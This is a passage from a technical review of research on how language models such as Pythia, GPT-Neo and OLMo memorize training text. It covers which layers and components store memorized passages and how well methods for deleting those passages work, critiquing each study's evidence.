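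The intervention also reproduced very little of the memorized text. With states copied from the last layer, the control model produced the next memorized token 85% of the time, which shows that the two models' states are mostly interchangeable. But it almost never produced four memorized tokens in a row, whichever single layer the states came from. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the memory is distributed across tokens. It also shows that general prediction was not enough to continue the passage, even after a correct first token. If the control guessed each later token correctly 25% of the time, an initial success rate of 60% would fall to about 1% by the fourth token, which is close to the observed decline.

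These results come from a model with 160 million parameters. The prompt experiment also covered a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the cross-model experiment did not. The spread of memory across layers may well differ in larger models.

### Freezing the attention heads

Huang and colleagues also tested which components have to change when a model memorizes something new. They planted passages in three versions of the 160-million-parameter model from step 80,000. Training could change only the MLP weights in the first, only the attention weights in the second, and all the weights in the third.

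When a passage appeared once in 10,000 examples, the model with frozen attention still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trainable model. So a model can memorize new passages without new attention patterns if they appear often enough. When passages appeared once in 50,000 examples, neither restricted model memorized them. Changing attention as well as the MLPs seems to help when passages appear less often.

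Huang and colleagues conclude that MLP changes are strictly necessary. The comparison is uneven, because the MLPs hold 35% of this model's weights and attention holds only 17%. The attention-only version therefore had about half as many weights in which to store new information. Still, the result matches the separate roles of attention and the MLP in the one-layer models of Nguyen and colleagues. It also supports the idea that head 0 in Pythia-1B helps the model read the prompt without storing passages, since the attention weights learned before a passage appears can be enough to recall it.

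### Better at language or better at memorizing

Later checkpoints could memorize longer stretches because they predict English better, which leaves less of a passage to store. They may also have become better at storing arbitrary information. The November 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues isolates the second possibility by using random bit strings, which can't be predicted.

The models had either one layer or twelve, and some strings appeared far more often than others. When Nguyen and colleagues switched to new strings partway through training, accuracy fell to chance at once, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The models had learned nothing about the new strings in advance, so practice at memorizing must have made them better at it. The researchers call this improvement meta-memorization.

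They also estimated how quickly the skill grows. Let $r(t)$ be the number of bits that one appearance of a string adds to memory at training step $t$, and $R(t)$ the running total of $r$ up to that step (unrelated to the $R$ above). If the string of frequency rank $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data, the model has memorized its $N$ bits at the step $\tau_k$ where

$$p_k\, R(\tau_k) \approx N$$

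The data followed $p_k \propto k^{-\rho}$ with $\rho = 1$, so the hundredth string appeared a hundredth as often as the first. The number of appearances needed fell with rank as $k^{-\alpha}$. Dividing the appearances by $p_k$ gives the time, $\tau_k \propto k^{\rho-\alpha}$. If the memorization rate grows as $r(t) \propto t^{\beta}$, the running total grows as $t^{\beta+1}$, and the equation above holds at every rank only if

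$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{\rho-\alpha}$$

The measured $\alpha$ was about 0.7 for the twelve-layer models and 0.85 for the one-layer ones, which gives a $\beta$ of about 2.3 and 5.7 respectively. Doubling the training time would then multiply the memorization rate by about 5 or 50, up to a limit that was higher for larger models. These exponents are uncertain, since a small error in $\alpha$ changes $\beta$ a lot when $\alpha$ is close to 1. There may also be a selection effect, because a rare string that needs many appearances never gets them, so the rare strings a model does memorize are the easy ones. Replacing the strings avoids this problem because strings of equal frequency can be compared before and after practice.

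After the switch, the largest one-layer model memorized some strings from a single appearance, which shows that a transformer already trained on similar material can learn a string that quickly. This is consistent with the result for Pythia, because a string counted as memorized at 90% average accuracy per bit, where guessing gives 50%. If errors were independent, a model with 90% accuracy would get 32 bits in a row right only about 3% of the time.

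Later Pythia checkpoints also memorized longer stretches of shuffled text, where grammar is of little use. This is what we would expect if they had gained a general skill at memorizing. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model could acquire such a skill from the arbitrary strings in its training data, such as web addresses and the digits of π. In most comparisons, though, models memorized the original passages better than the shuffled ones, which suggests that language skill also helps. Better models therefore probably gain both skills, in unknown proportions.

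Shuffled text does not fully separate memorization from language modeling, however, because a shuffled news story keeps its vocabulary, and a better language model can use the topic to narrow down the next token even when the order is random. Planting strings of randomly drawn tokens at several checkpoints, and measuring the bits learned instead of the length recited, would separate the two skills better. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* shows that features of a model before fine-tuning predict which texts it will memorize, even across subject areas and model families, but either skill could produce that result.

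A general skill at memorizing would still be general machinery, since the model would use it for every new text, but it might not be the same machinery the model uses for grammar. Nguyen and colleagues did not train on language. As a next step, they propose using data with controlled amounts of structure to find out whether learning reusable patterns strengthens meta-memorization or competes with it.

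## Starting a memorized passage, continuing it, and guessing it

Most of the experiments so far treat memorized passages as a single group. But a model might use one mechanism to start a passage and another to continue it, and it might not need memory at all for text it can work out from the prompt. Averaging over all memorized passages would then hide the differences between these mechanisms.

### Circuits for starting and continuing

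In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for separate mechanisms in GPT-Neo 125M, the model in which Stoehr and colleagues had found head 2. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are mainly attention heads and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other, and the model has about 32,500 edges. A circuit is the smallest set of edges that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task.

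The researchers searched about 16 million 100-token passages from Wikipedia and found 4,047 that the model completed perfectly from the first 50 tokens. They then removed tokens from the end of each prompt until the model stopped reproducing the memorized text. For example, the article on Franz Beckert goes straight from the 1936 Olympics to its reference list, but with a shorter prompt the model instead writes that Beckert was born in Berlin.

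They built two sets of contrasting pairs from these shortened prompts. The prompts in a continuing pair differ only in their last token, with one ending in the token from the memorized text and the other in the token the model prefers. For example, the model writes "He" after "a Polish weightlifter." and "competed" after "a Polish weightlifter who".

A starting pair combines a shortened prompt with a similar passage that the model has not memorized. One memorized article has a full stop after "South Korean fencer", but the model writes "who" when given the shortened prompt. In the paired article, about a South Korean sprinter, the model does write the full stop.

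Lasy and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each edge contributes to the difference between the two prompts. They then swapped the signals on the highest-scoring edges from one run into the other. If a measure of the model's output is $m_0$ before the swap, $m_1$ after swapping every edge, and $m$ after swapping only the chosen edges, the chosen edges account for a share

$$F = \frac{m - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}$$

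of the full effect. They looked for the smallest set of edges with a share of at least 85%.

The starting circuit had 141 edges, or 0.43% of the total, and the continuing circuit had 14. These sizes depend heavily on the measure. The 141 edges were enough to shift the memorized token's lead over the model's own choice. When Lasy and colleagues measured the memorized token's score alone, they needed at least 1,923 edges.

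They then tried each circuit on the other task. In the continuing pairs, swapping the starting circuit's edges reduced how often the model chose the memorized token from 97% to 13%, the same effect as swapping every edge. In the starting pairs, the 14-edge continuing circuit produced only 41% of the full effect, and it lowered the memorized token's score instead of raising it. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that start a recitation can also maintain it, but circuits that only maintain it cannot start it.

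Part of this asymmetry comes from the circuits' different sizes. Another continuing circuit, with 141 edges, produced 73% of the full effect on the starting pairs, so the difference between circuits of equal size is one of degree.

A more serious problem is that neither prompt in a starting pair makes the model recite anything. In one run it departs from the memorized text, and in the other it reads text it has not memorized. The swap may transfer only whatever makes the model end a sentence after "sprinter". Most of the paper's examples are short biographies of athletes, which follow a common template, so the choice between a full stop and "who" need not involve memory.

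The continuing pairs have a similar weakness. The two prompts differ only in their last token, so the circuit must at least carry that token's identity forward. "He" is also a natural start to the next sentence about a weightlifter. Running the same search on biographies the model has not memorized would show whether either circuit is specific to memorized text.

### Preventing and restoring memorized text

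Lasy and colleagues also tested the circuits on continuing pairs from code, emails and web pages. The table shows how often the model chose the memorized token before and after they swapped the 141 edges of the starting circuit. They moved signals from the diverging run into the memorized one in the preventing direction, and did the reverse in the restoring direction.

| Text | Preventing: before | Preventing: after | Restoring: before | Restoring: after |
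|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 97.4% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 68.9% |
| GitHub code | 77.6% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 50.0% |
| Enron emails | 86.4% | 3.3% | 19.6% | 51.5% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 90.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 47.4% |

They conclude that the mechanisms that prevent memorized output work across kinds of text, while those that induce it are more specific. But prevention is easy, since almost any disturbance can stop a model from choosing one particular token. Swapping only some of the edges often did this without making the model choose the token from the diverging run. On the web pages, the model chose neither that token nor the memorized one in at least half of the cases after the swap. When they swapped the 14 edges of the continuing circuit instead, it chose neither in at least 78%. Swapping every edge, which replaces one run completely with the other, still left at least 12% of such cases.

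Restoring the right token is less likely to happen by accident, and these results carry over to other texts better than the conclusion suggests. The 141 edges closed two-thirds of the gap on Wikipedia and 48% to 59% on the other three. Some of the same edges evidently matter for all four, though they may only be part of how the model generally passes on the latest token.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger circuit controls when the model uses memorized content, while the content is spread through the model. That would fit the evidence from Pythia that a few attention heads help process the prompt and the MLPs store most of the text. But their experiment is weak evidence for a trigger because it doesn't compare runs that begin reciting with runs that don't. They do not report whether head 2 in layer 1 belongs to either circuit.

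### Sorting passages by their attention patterns

Dentan and colleagues sort memorized passages into kinds, rather than dividing a recitation into stages as Lasy and colleagues do. They reasoned that if a model produces two kinds of passage in different ways, its attention should also differ between them. They tested this with the small image-recognition networks mentioned earlier.

For a 64-token passage, the attention weights of one head form a 64-by-64 grid. Each row shows how much one token draws on each earlier token. A repeated phrase appears as a diagonal line, because each word attends to its earlier match. Dentan and colleagues merged the heads of each layer into one grid, taking either the largest value or the average at each position, then stacked the layers' grids like the colour channels of an image. The classifying networks had between 155,000 and 326,000 parameters and trained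 on 4,000 passages of each kind from Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters.

They compared 54 ways of dividing the passages and judged each by the lowest F1 score the networks achieved on any of its categories. F1 penalizes both missed passages and false matches. The division into recited, reconstructed, recollected and non-memorized text scored 64.7%. The best division had only three categories and scored 89.0%. With it, the networks classified about 90% of test passages correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing.

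Its categories are guessed, recalled and non-memorized text. A memorized passage counts as guessed if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if its prompt and continuation overlap by at least 50% on either of two standard measures of shared wording. All other memorized passages count as recalled. One guessed example is a list of software packages in which each line repeats most of the line above. It has five copies in the training data, so it counts as recollected under the older scheme. One recalled example, a news commentary on the Germanwings pilot, has 783 copies.

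Dentan and colleagues describe the guessed share of memorized text as significant but don't give a figure. The name "guessed" is also slightly misleading, since their rule measures repetition. A continuation such as "thank you very much" shares no words with most prompts, so the rule would miss it even though any competent model could guess it. A passage that repeats half of its prompt, on the other hand, may still contain other words the model has to remember.

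The overlap rule adds little to the older category of templates. A three-way division that treats only repeating and counting templates as guessed scored 87.7% on its worst category and averaged 90.7% over all three, slightly above the winning scheme's 89.9%. The solid finding is that highly repetitive memorized text has a recognizable attention pattern.

Even this doesn't show that the pattern belongs to a special form of memorization. A model presumably attends to repeated lines in much the same way whether or not it has memorized them. If the test also included repetitive passages that the model can't complete, it would show how much the networks learned about memorization and how much about repetition.

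### Rarely duplicated text and the layers involved

The networks correctly classified only 67% of recollected text, which has few copies and no simple pattern. They labeled 18% as templates, 9% as heavily copied text, and the rest as non-memorized text. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorizing a passage from a few copies is not a distinct mechanism and may be an illusion.

This goes further than the results support. A score of 67% is far above the 25% expected from guessing among four categories. In another comparison, the networks had to separate non-memorized passages, memorized passages with at most five copies, and memorized passages with more. They scored 80.4% on the worst category, so attention patterns vary with the number of copies. But the variation could reflect content, because rarely copied memorized passages include many templates while heavily copied ones include many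 licences. The test therefore neither establishes nor rules out a separate mechanism for rare text.

Dentan and colleagues traced gradients back through the classifying networks to see which attention patterns the classifications relied on, keeping only the positions that favoured the correct category over the others. In Pythia-12B, guessed passages stood out most in the sixth of 36 layers, where tokens in the continuation attended to matching tokens in the prompt. Recalled passages stood out in the last six layers.

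Dentan and colleagues use this contrast to reconcile Menta and colleagues' late-layer result with the low-layer head that Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples in the GPT-Neo study were code, and argue that the low-layer result reflects the regular syntax of code more than recall.

That may explain some of the evidence from low layers, but it can't explain all of it. Eichin and colleagues removed code and repetitive text from their sample and still found that learning and overwriting were strongest in the lower layers. Huang and colleagues excluded the tokens that a model without the planted passages could already predict, and the components most specific to the passages were still in low layers. The two accounts are compatible if low layers identify a recalled passage and the last layers produce its words. The classifying networks take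 only attention weights as input, so they could easily miss text that the MLPs store.

### Twenty models from six families

GPT-Neo and Pythia were trained on the Pile, and models with other training data might behave differently. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Bowen Chen, Namgi Han and Yusuke Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. It used 32-token prompts and continuations throughout.

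Chen and colleagues added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer and compared the attention heads' later behaviour with a run without noise. In every model family, the disturbance was largest in the early layers and then shrank, but it shrank less for memorized text. They take this as a hint that memorization has specific components. But, as with the confidence gap in pruned models, the cause could simply be failed recall, since a model that has lost a passage goes on to process ordinary text.

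They also replaced the output of one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, and counted how many tokens of the memorized continuation changed. For each passage, they took the 20% of heads whose replacement changed the most tokens, and compared these sets across passages. In Pythia-12B, two passages from the same kind of text shared about 81% of these heads, while passages from different kinds shared about 26%, close to the 20% expected by chance.

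In most models, a small number of heads ranked in the top 20% for every kind of text. The share was 3.1% in the largest OLMo 2 model and 1.4% in the largest OLMo 3 model, but zero in Pythia-12B and the two larger StarCoder models. Chen and colleagues suggest that these shared heads are crucial to memorization itself. But they measured importance only on memorized text, so these heads may matter just as much for code, prose and mathematics that the model hasn't memorized.

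Which layers held the important heads depended on the model family. The early layers usually mattered most. In Pythia, importance then fell steadily, while in OLMo 1 it rose again around the middle layers. The importance profiles of different Pythia models had an average similarity of almost 0.9, and the three OLMo generations also resembled one another. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, was the least like the others. So a finding about which layers matter in Pythia may hold for larger Pythia models but not for another family.

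### What a mixed sample does to the results

Suppose a researcher counts 100 passages as memorized, but the model guesses 60 of them by copying patterns from the prompt and recalls only 40 from memory. Removing the attention heads that copy patterns stops the model from producing the 60 guessed passages and also makes it worse at ordinary text with repeated names or phrases. The researcher would report that memorization fell by 60% and relies on general machinery, even though the model still recalls the other 40 passages. Mixing guessed and recalled passages can therefore make memorization look more dependent on general machinery than it would in a sample of recalled passages alone.

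If a researcher checks for side effects only on prose with little repetition, the copying heads will seem to affect only memorized text, so they will look like dedicated memorization heads.

Chen and colleagues' data show that an intervention can affect different kinds of memorized text very unequally. In Pythia-12B, 74% of the memorized passages came from sources they class as structural. Among the passages the model still reproduced under the strongest noise, that share was 91%, so structural passages survived about 3.5 times as often as the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 1 model, the share rose from 50% to 91%. It hardly changed in the larger OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models, so the problem may be much smaller in those models.

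These categories are only a rough guide to what a model can guess. For Pythia, the structural group includes code, emails and European Parliament proceedings, while a collection of mathematics problems counts as free text. Free text also rose from 5.5% of memorized passages in Pythia-1B to 8.6% in Pythia-12B, so differences between small and large models may partly reflect what kinds of text they memorized. Fine-tuning raises the same issue, since *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* attributes much of the memorization of emails and chats to duplicated and templated text.

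Recall itself seems to use some general machinery. Huang and colleagues and Eichin and colleagues both excluded much of the guessable text, and their results still point to parts of the model that recall shares with ordinary prediction. Samples that mix guessed and recalled passages therefore can't explain all the evidence for general machinery. We don't know how much more general recall looks in a mixed sample, because the main ablation studies do not report the two kinds of passage separately.

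Dentan and colleagues propose doing this with Menta and colleagues' method of switching off attention. If guessed passages depend mainly on low layers, the model should still reproduce many of them without attention in the last quarter of its layers. Menta and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since exact recall fell almost to zero whichever quarter they switched it off in. Either their heavily memorized sample contained few guessed passages, or guessed passages need the late layers too.

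Such a test would also need a better way to identify guesses than counting repeated words. One option is to compare passages with unseen text, as Cooper and colleagues do in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They count a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than predictability alone would explain. Sorting passages this way before removing any heads would keep the recalled group free of text that any capable model could have produced.

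## Attempts to delete memorized passages, retested with altered prompts

Trying to delete a memorized passage tests whether it has dedicated weights more directly than studying gradients or attention patterns does. If it has them, deleting those weights should not otherwise harm the model, and no new prompt should bring the passage back. But testing with only the original prompt cannot show whether the model has lost the passage or has only stopped responding to that prompt.

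Huang and colleagues tested this difference on GPT-Neo 125M with three deletion methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the unwanted passage. Sparse fine-tuning, from *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Neuron pruning searches for the MLP neurons that matter most for reciting the passage and sets their outputs to zero, without retraining the model.

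### Shifted and reworded prompts

Each passage had a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation that the original model recited. After applying a deletion method, Huang and colleagues either extended the prompt up to 20 tokens into the continuation or cut up to about 30 tokens from its beginning. They also replaced one word at a time with a similar word suggested by ChatGPT. They generated about 1,000 altered prompts per passage and recorded the longest match that any of them produced. The table gives the average number of matching tokens.

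| Method | Original prompt | Best shifted prompt | Best reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%.

Taking the best result from so many prompts exaggerates how easily the text comes back. If each altered prompt had an independent chance of about 1 in 1,750 of recovering a deleted passage, trying 1,000 of them would be enough to produce the whole rise. But a model is very unlikely to produce 50 correct tokens by luck, so even one success shows that it still held most of the passage, unless the prompt revealed the text.

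The increase for neuron pruning is weaker evidence. Some shifted prompts contain part of the continuation, and many of the passages are web forms or code, so the model could match 14 tokens by guessing. Testing the same prompt changes on passages the model never memorized would show how much of the increase comes from guessing. The pruned model also often responded to altered prompts with repetitive text, so its short matches may reflect damage as much as forgetting.

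Huang and colleagues conclude that these methods do not completely remove the memorized information, and attribute the difficulty to its entanglement with general language ability. A simpler explanation for the two training methods is that they raised the loss on the passage after one prompt, and that objective did not discourage the model from reciting the passage after a different one. Training may have changed whichever weights most easily broke the link between that prompt and the passage. A fairer test would train against many altered prompts, then try new ones.

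### Neurons found for one passage

The pruning method comes from *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023), which introduced two benchmarks for methods that try to locate memorized text within a model.

The first benchmark tested whether five search methods could find neurons in which the researchers had deliberately stored a sentence. The researchers used 156 sentences that the models had not seen in training, each defining something that became well known in 2021, such as a coronavirus variant. For each sentence, they chose a small random set of MLP neurons and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence.

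The best method, Hard Concrete, searches for a small set of neurons that lets the model still recite the text. When Chang and colleagues had used 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B and had the method select the same number, it found 46% of them, so more than half of its selections were wrong. When it selected five times as many, it found 82%. Random selection would find 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively.

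The other benchmark used 505 passages that each Pythia model had memorized in its original training. Chang and colleagues searched for the neurons behind one passage, pruned them, and measured accuracy on that passage and on the others. In Pythia-6.9B, pruning 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest reduced accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target passage and by 14.7 on the other memorized passages. Pruning the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on either. Accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text, so the fragility of exact match does not explain the drop.

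Deleting one passage often damaged the model's recall of related ones. In GPT-2-XL, deleting one mailing address impaired recall of other addresses, and deleting a passage from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible affected recall of the other two. Chang and colleagues leave open whether models store related passages in shared neurons or the search fails to tell their neurons apart.

Their first benchmark gives the second explanation some support, because the search selects many wrong neurons even when the right ones are known. The objective also has the same flaw as the gradient scores in the GPT-Neo study, in that it does not penalize neurons that are also necessary for other text.

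### Searching for weights that other text does not need

In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) began with a method called Subnet. It trains a mask, which marks each weight as in or out, to find a small set of weights that is important for reciting the memorized text. It then sets those weights to zero. Their improved version, BalancedSubnet, also trains the mask on text the model should keep, and penalizes it for including weights that matter for that text.

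They tried both, along with several other methods, on the memorized Pythia passages that Chang and colleagues published. The table gives the share of passages each model still reproduced and each model's perplexity on test text.

| Method | 2.8B: reproduced | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: reproduced | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 21.98 | 89.3% | 19.46 |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7% | 31.75 | 13.7% | 26.98 |
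| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.08 | 3.2% | 29.41 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.02 | 6.5% | 22.73 |

In the smaller model, the two masks removed almost the same amount of memorized text, but perplexity rose by 37% with Subnet and by only 5% with BalancedSubnet. Most of the harm from Subnet therefore came from how it chose the weights and was avoidable. In the larger model, BalancedSubnet still raised perplexity by 17%, a substantial increase.

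These results weaken the claim that deletion must damage a model, but they don't show that memorization has dedicated components. Sakarvadia and colleagues counted exact continuations of the original prompts, so slight general damage may explain part of the drop in that count, and shifted or reworded prompts might bring some passages back. They also removed the passages as a group, which is easier than removing one memorized passage and sparing the rest, the task Chang and colleagues had set.

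Ordinary training can also remove memorized text without harm, at least in a tiny model. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 7.2 million parameters on Wikipedia and planted slightly corrupted passages in the data. The model could recite 13% of them. After five more passes through the uncorrupted data, it could recite none, and its perplexity improved from 56.87 to 51.74. The extra training took about an hour, compared with a minute and a half for BalancedSubnet. The result fits the evidence from Pythia that training on other text overwrites recited passages.

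### Changing the output of a neuron

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to remove only the part of a neuron's effect that helps produce a memorized word, whereas pruning removes the neuron's entire effect.

Each MLP neuron adds a vector $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is how strongly the neuron responds to the current input and $v_i$ is a fixed output vector. The model also has a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary. The larger the product $u_t^\top v_i$, the more the neuron raises that token's score when $a_i$ is positive. The method picks a word in the memorized continuation, finds neurons that contribute to it, and changes their output vectors by

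$$\Delta v_i = \delta_i\,(WW^\top)^{-1}u_t$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the desired change in the product, and the columns of $W$ are the vectors of all the tokens. Of all possible changes, this one comes closest to altering the score of $t$ by $\delta_i$ while leaving every other token's score unchanged.

The edit makes only a fraction $c_t = u_t^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}u_t$ of the intended change, because the vectors of different tokens overlap. With the study's settings, the edit multiplies a neuron's contribution to the target word's score by $1 - 21c_t$. If $c_t$ is 0.2, the factor is −3.2, so the neuron now lowers the score by more than it used to raise it. If $c_t$ is 0.02, the factor is 0.58, so the neuron still raises the score, but by less than before.

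In a version that edited one position per passage, all 28 passages with a typical $c_t$ below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those at 0.2 or above. Because $c_t$ depends only on the vocabulary vectors, not on where the model stores a passage, a researcher who read these failures as signs of entanglement could easily be wrong.

The full method chooses the positions where an edit should have the most effect for its size. Hakimi and colleagues tested it on 634 passages from the training data of OLMo-7B, each with a 20-token continuation that the model reproduced at least approximately. After up to five vector updates per passage, the model still reproduced 14.5% of the continuations under greedy decoding. When the researchers also tried beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once, and random sampling, they recovered 24.5%. For REVS, an earlier method that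 also edits output vectors, the corresponding figures were 12.6% and 32.0%, with about 376 updates per passage. With up to 20 updates, the new method left 2.1% recoverable.

In the other three models, OLMo-1B, SmolLM-360M and Llama2-7B, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than the edits did. The edits also damaged predictions of the same words in unrelated contexts. In a test on OLMo-7B, edits with five updates damaged 19.3% of these predictions and edits with 20 updates damaged 53.3%, compared with 4.1% for REVS. When Hakimi and colleagues left 100 five-update edits in place together, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.59 by between 1.5 and 108, depending on the order of the edits.

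Such side effects are to be expected because the method selects neurons that push the model toward a particular word, and other sentences will often need the same push. Most of the edits were in the last eight layers, which suggests that they suppress the output of memorized words but leave the underlying memory largely intact. Hakimi and colleagues say that their results do not establish that the underlying information was removed. They used the original prompt in every recovery test, so altered prompts might recover more memorized text.

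### A signal that marks memorized text

A model might also contain a signal that reveals memorized text but not use it to recite that text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for such a signal with a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the residual stream. They trained it to distinguish memorized passages, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, from paraphrases in a similar style, then tested it on a passage left out of training. They subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe at telling two sets of unmemorized paraphrases apart from the first probe's accuracy. In Pythia-70M, the difference peaked at 0.643 after the fourth layer.

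The probe reads a single direction $\hat w$ in the residual stream. Rupa and Andy removed it at that depth by replacing each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

The difference in accuracy fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages. Across seven passages, the average log-probability of the memorized text fell by at most 0.116 per token, which makes each token at most about 11% less likely on average. So a direction can identify memorized text without recall depending on it. Likewise, recall need not depend on attention heads that behave differently on memorized passages.

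However, the signal partly returned in later layers, so the model could still have used it there. The probe may also detect more than memorization. In a Pythia-70M with random weights, which had memorized nothing, the average difference across layers was 0.188, more than half of the 0.323 in the trained model. Some of the probe's signal must therefore come from differences in wording. For example, one paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied", which is unusual for a licence.

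Rupa and Andy also found the reverse, in which the model stopped reciting but the probe still worked. They trained a four-layer model to recite one planted sentence and traced its recall to one of 32 attention heads. Editing that head reduced the probability of recall from 1 to about 0.0001, yet the probe's accuracy stayed at 100%. Rupa and Andy take this as evidence that the model still encodes the sentence. But the probe only detects whether text looks memorized, so its accuracy doesn't show that anyone could still extract the words.

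### Deletion when the location is known

Most of these failures could be because the memory is inseparable from the rest of the model or because the method changed the wrong weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations by planting information in weights they had chosen.

Researchers continued training OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, which were the only weights that text about that group could change. Ordinary text could change all the weights. The task was to make the models forget three groups and remember the other three.

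Boglioni and colleagues then scored deletion methods by how accurately they targeted the right weights, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most accurate published method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, although it stopped the model from giving most of the addresses. The researchers also specified which weights a simple gradient method should change. This removed slightly more than SimNPO and did less harm to the model's general ability. The resulting model also leaked the fewest addresses after further training on other people's details, which can bring deleted information back. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO withstood the same retraining equally well, so knowing the location did not always help.

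The weights that held the addresses were also trained on ordinary text, so they were not dedicated to the addresses. Even so, the method given the location of those weights could remove the addresses without much damage. Memorized text can therefore be removable even when it shares weights with ordinary prediction.

This is less certain for long passages learned in ordinary training. Boglioni and colleagues planted short facts and confined them to a small share of the weights, while ordinary training can spread a passage much more widely. A failed deletion would be strong evidence of entanglement only if the same search method could reliably find passages planted in known places. Hard Concrete, the best method in Chang and colleagues' test, found fewer than half of the neurons used for planting when it was limited to selecting that same number.

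## Removing weight directions that few inputs share in OLMo-2

Chang, Sakarvadia, Hakimi and their colleagues started with the passages they wanted a model to forget. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for something that memorized passages have in common in the weights, so that a developer could suppress recitation in general without a list of passages. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and their main subject was OLMo-2 7B.

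They removed directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights, so it can span multiple neurons, as the directions did in Saha and colleagues' small recurrent networks.

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Merullo and colleagues sorted weight directions by the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss grows as the weights move away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ along a direction with curvature $c$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\varepsilon^2$. A direction is sharp if $c$ is large and flat if $c$ is close to zero.

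Merullo and colleagues argue that weight directions used for memorization look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorized example is unusually sharp, because exact recall depends on precise weights and a small change can ruin it. But few texts share the directions that a memorized passage depends on. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 on one passage in 1,000 and zero on the others has an average curvature of 0.1, which makes it look ten times flatter than a direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage.

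This method works only if different passages depend on different directions. If ten passages in every 1,000 shared the same sharp direction, its average would also be 1, and sorting by curvature could not separate it from general machinery. The method is suited to finding what is specific to each memory, but it could easily miss a bottleneck that all memorized passages share, as head 0 in Pythia-1B may be.

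The averages came from about 20 million tokens of training text, or roughly 39,000 sequences of 512 tokens. Most memorized passages presumably don't appear in a sample of that size, so directions that only those passages use would contribute no curvature.

### The K-FAC approximation and the edit

A full description of a weight matrix's curvature needs a table with one row and one column per weight, which is a trillion entries for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a standard approximation that would need only two tables of a million entries each for the same matrix.

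Let $a$ be the vector entering a weight matrix $W$, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector leaving it. To compute $g$, the method draws the next token from the model's own predictions, so it needs no labels. Now take a change to $W$ that reads from the input along a direction $v$ and writes to the output along a direction $u$. The slope of the loss along this change is $(u^\top g)(v^\top a)$. The average of the squared slope is the Fisher information, which serves as the measure of curvature, and K-FAC splits it into two factors:

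$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)^2 (v^\top a)^2\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top g)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top a)^2\big]$$

The split treats inputs and gradients as independent, which is wrong for a direction that only one passage uses. In the example above, suppose both factors are zero except on the one passage in 1,000. The true average is 0.1, but K-FAC multiplies two averages that each contain a factor of 1/1,000, which gives 0.0001. The approximation makes rarely used directions look even flatter than they are, which probably makes them easier to identify.

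The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on the sample and compute the average of $aa^\top$, called $A$, and the average of $gg^\top$, called $G$.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both. Those of $A$ are input directions $v_j$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ that measure how strongly the inputs use them. Those of $G$ are output directions $u_i$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that measure how strongly the loss depends on them.
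3. Rewrite $W$ as a sum of pairs, $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$, and give each pair a curvature mass of $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
4. Keep the pairs with the most mass until they hold a chosen share of the total, and set the other coefficients $C_{ij}$ to zero.

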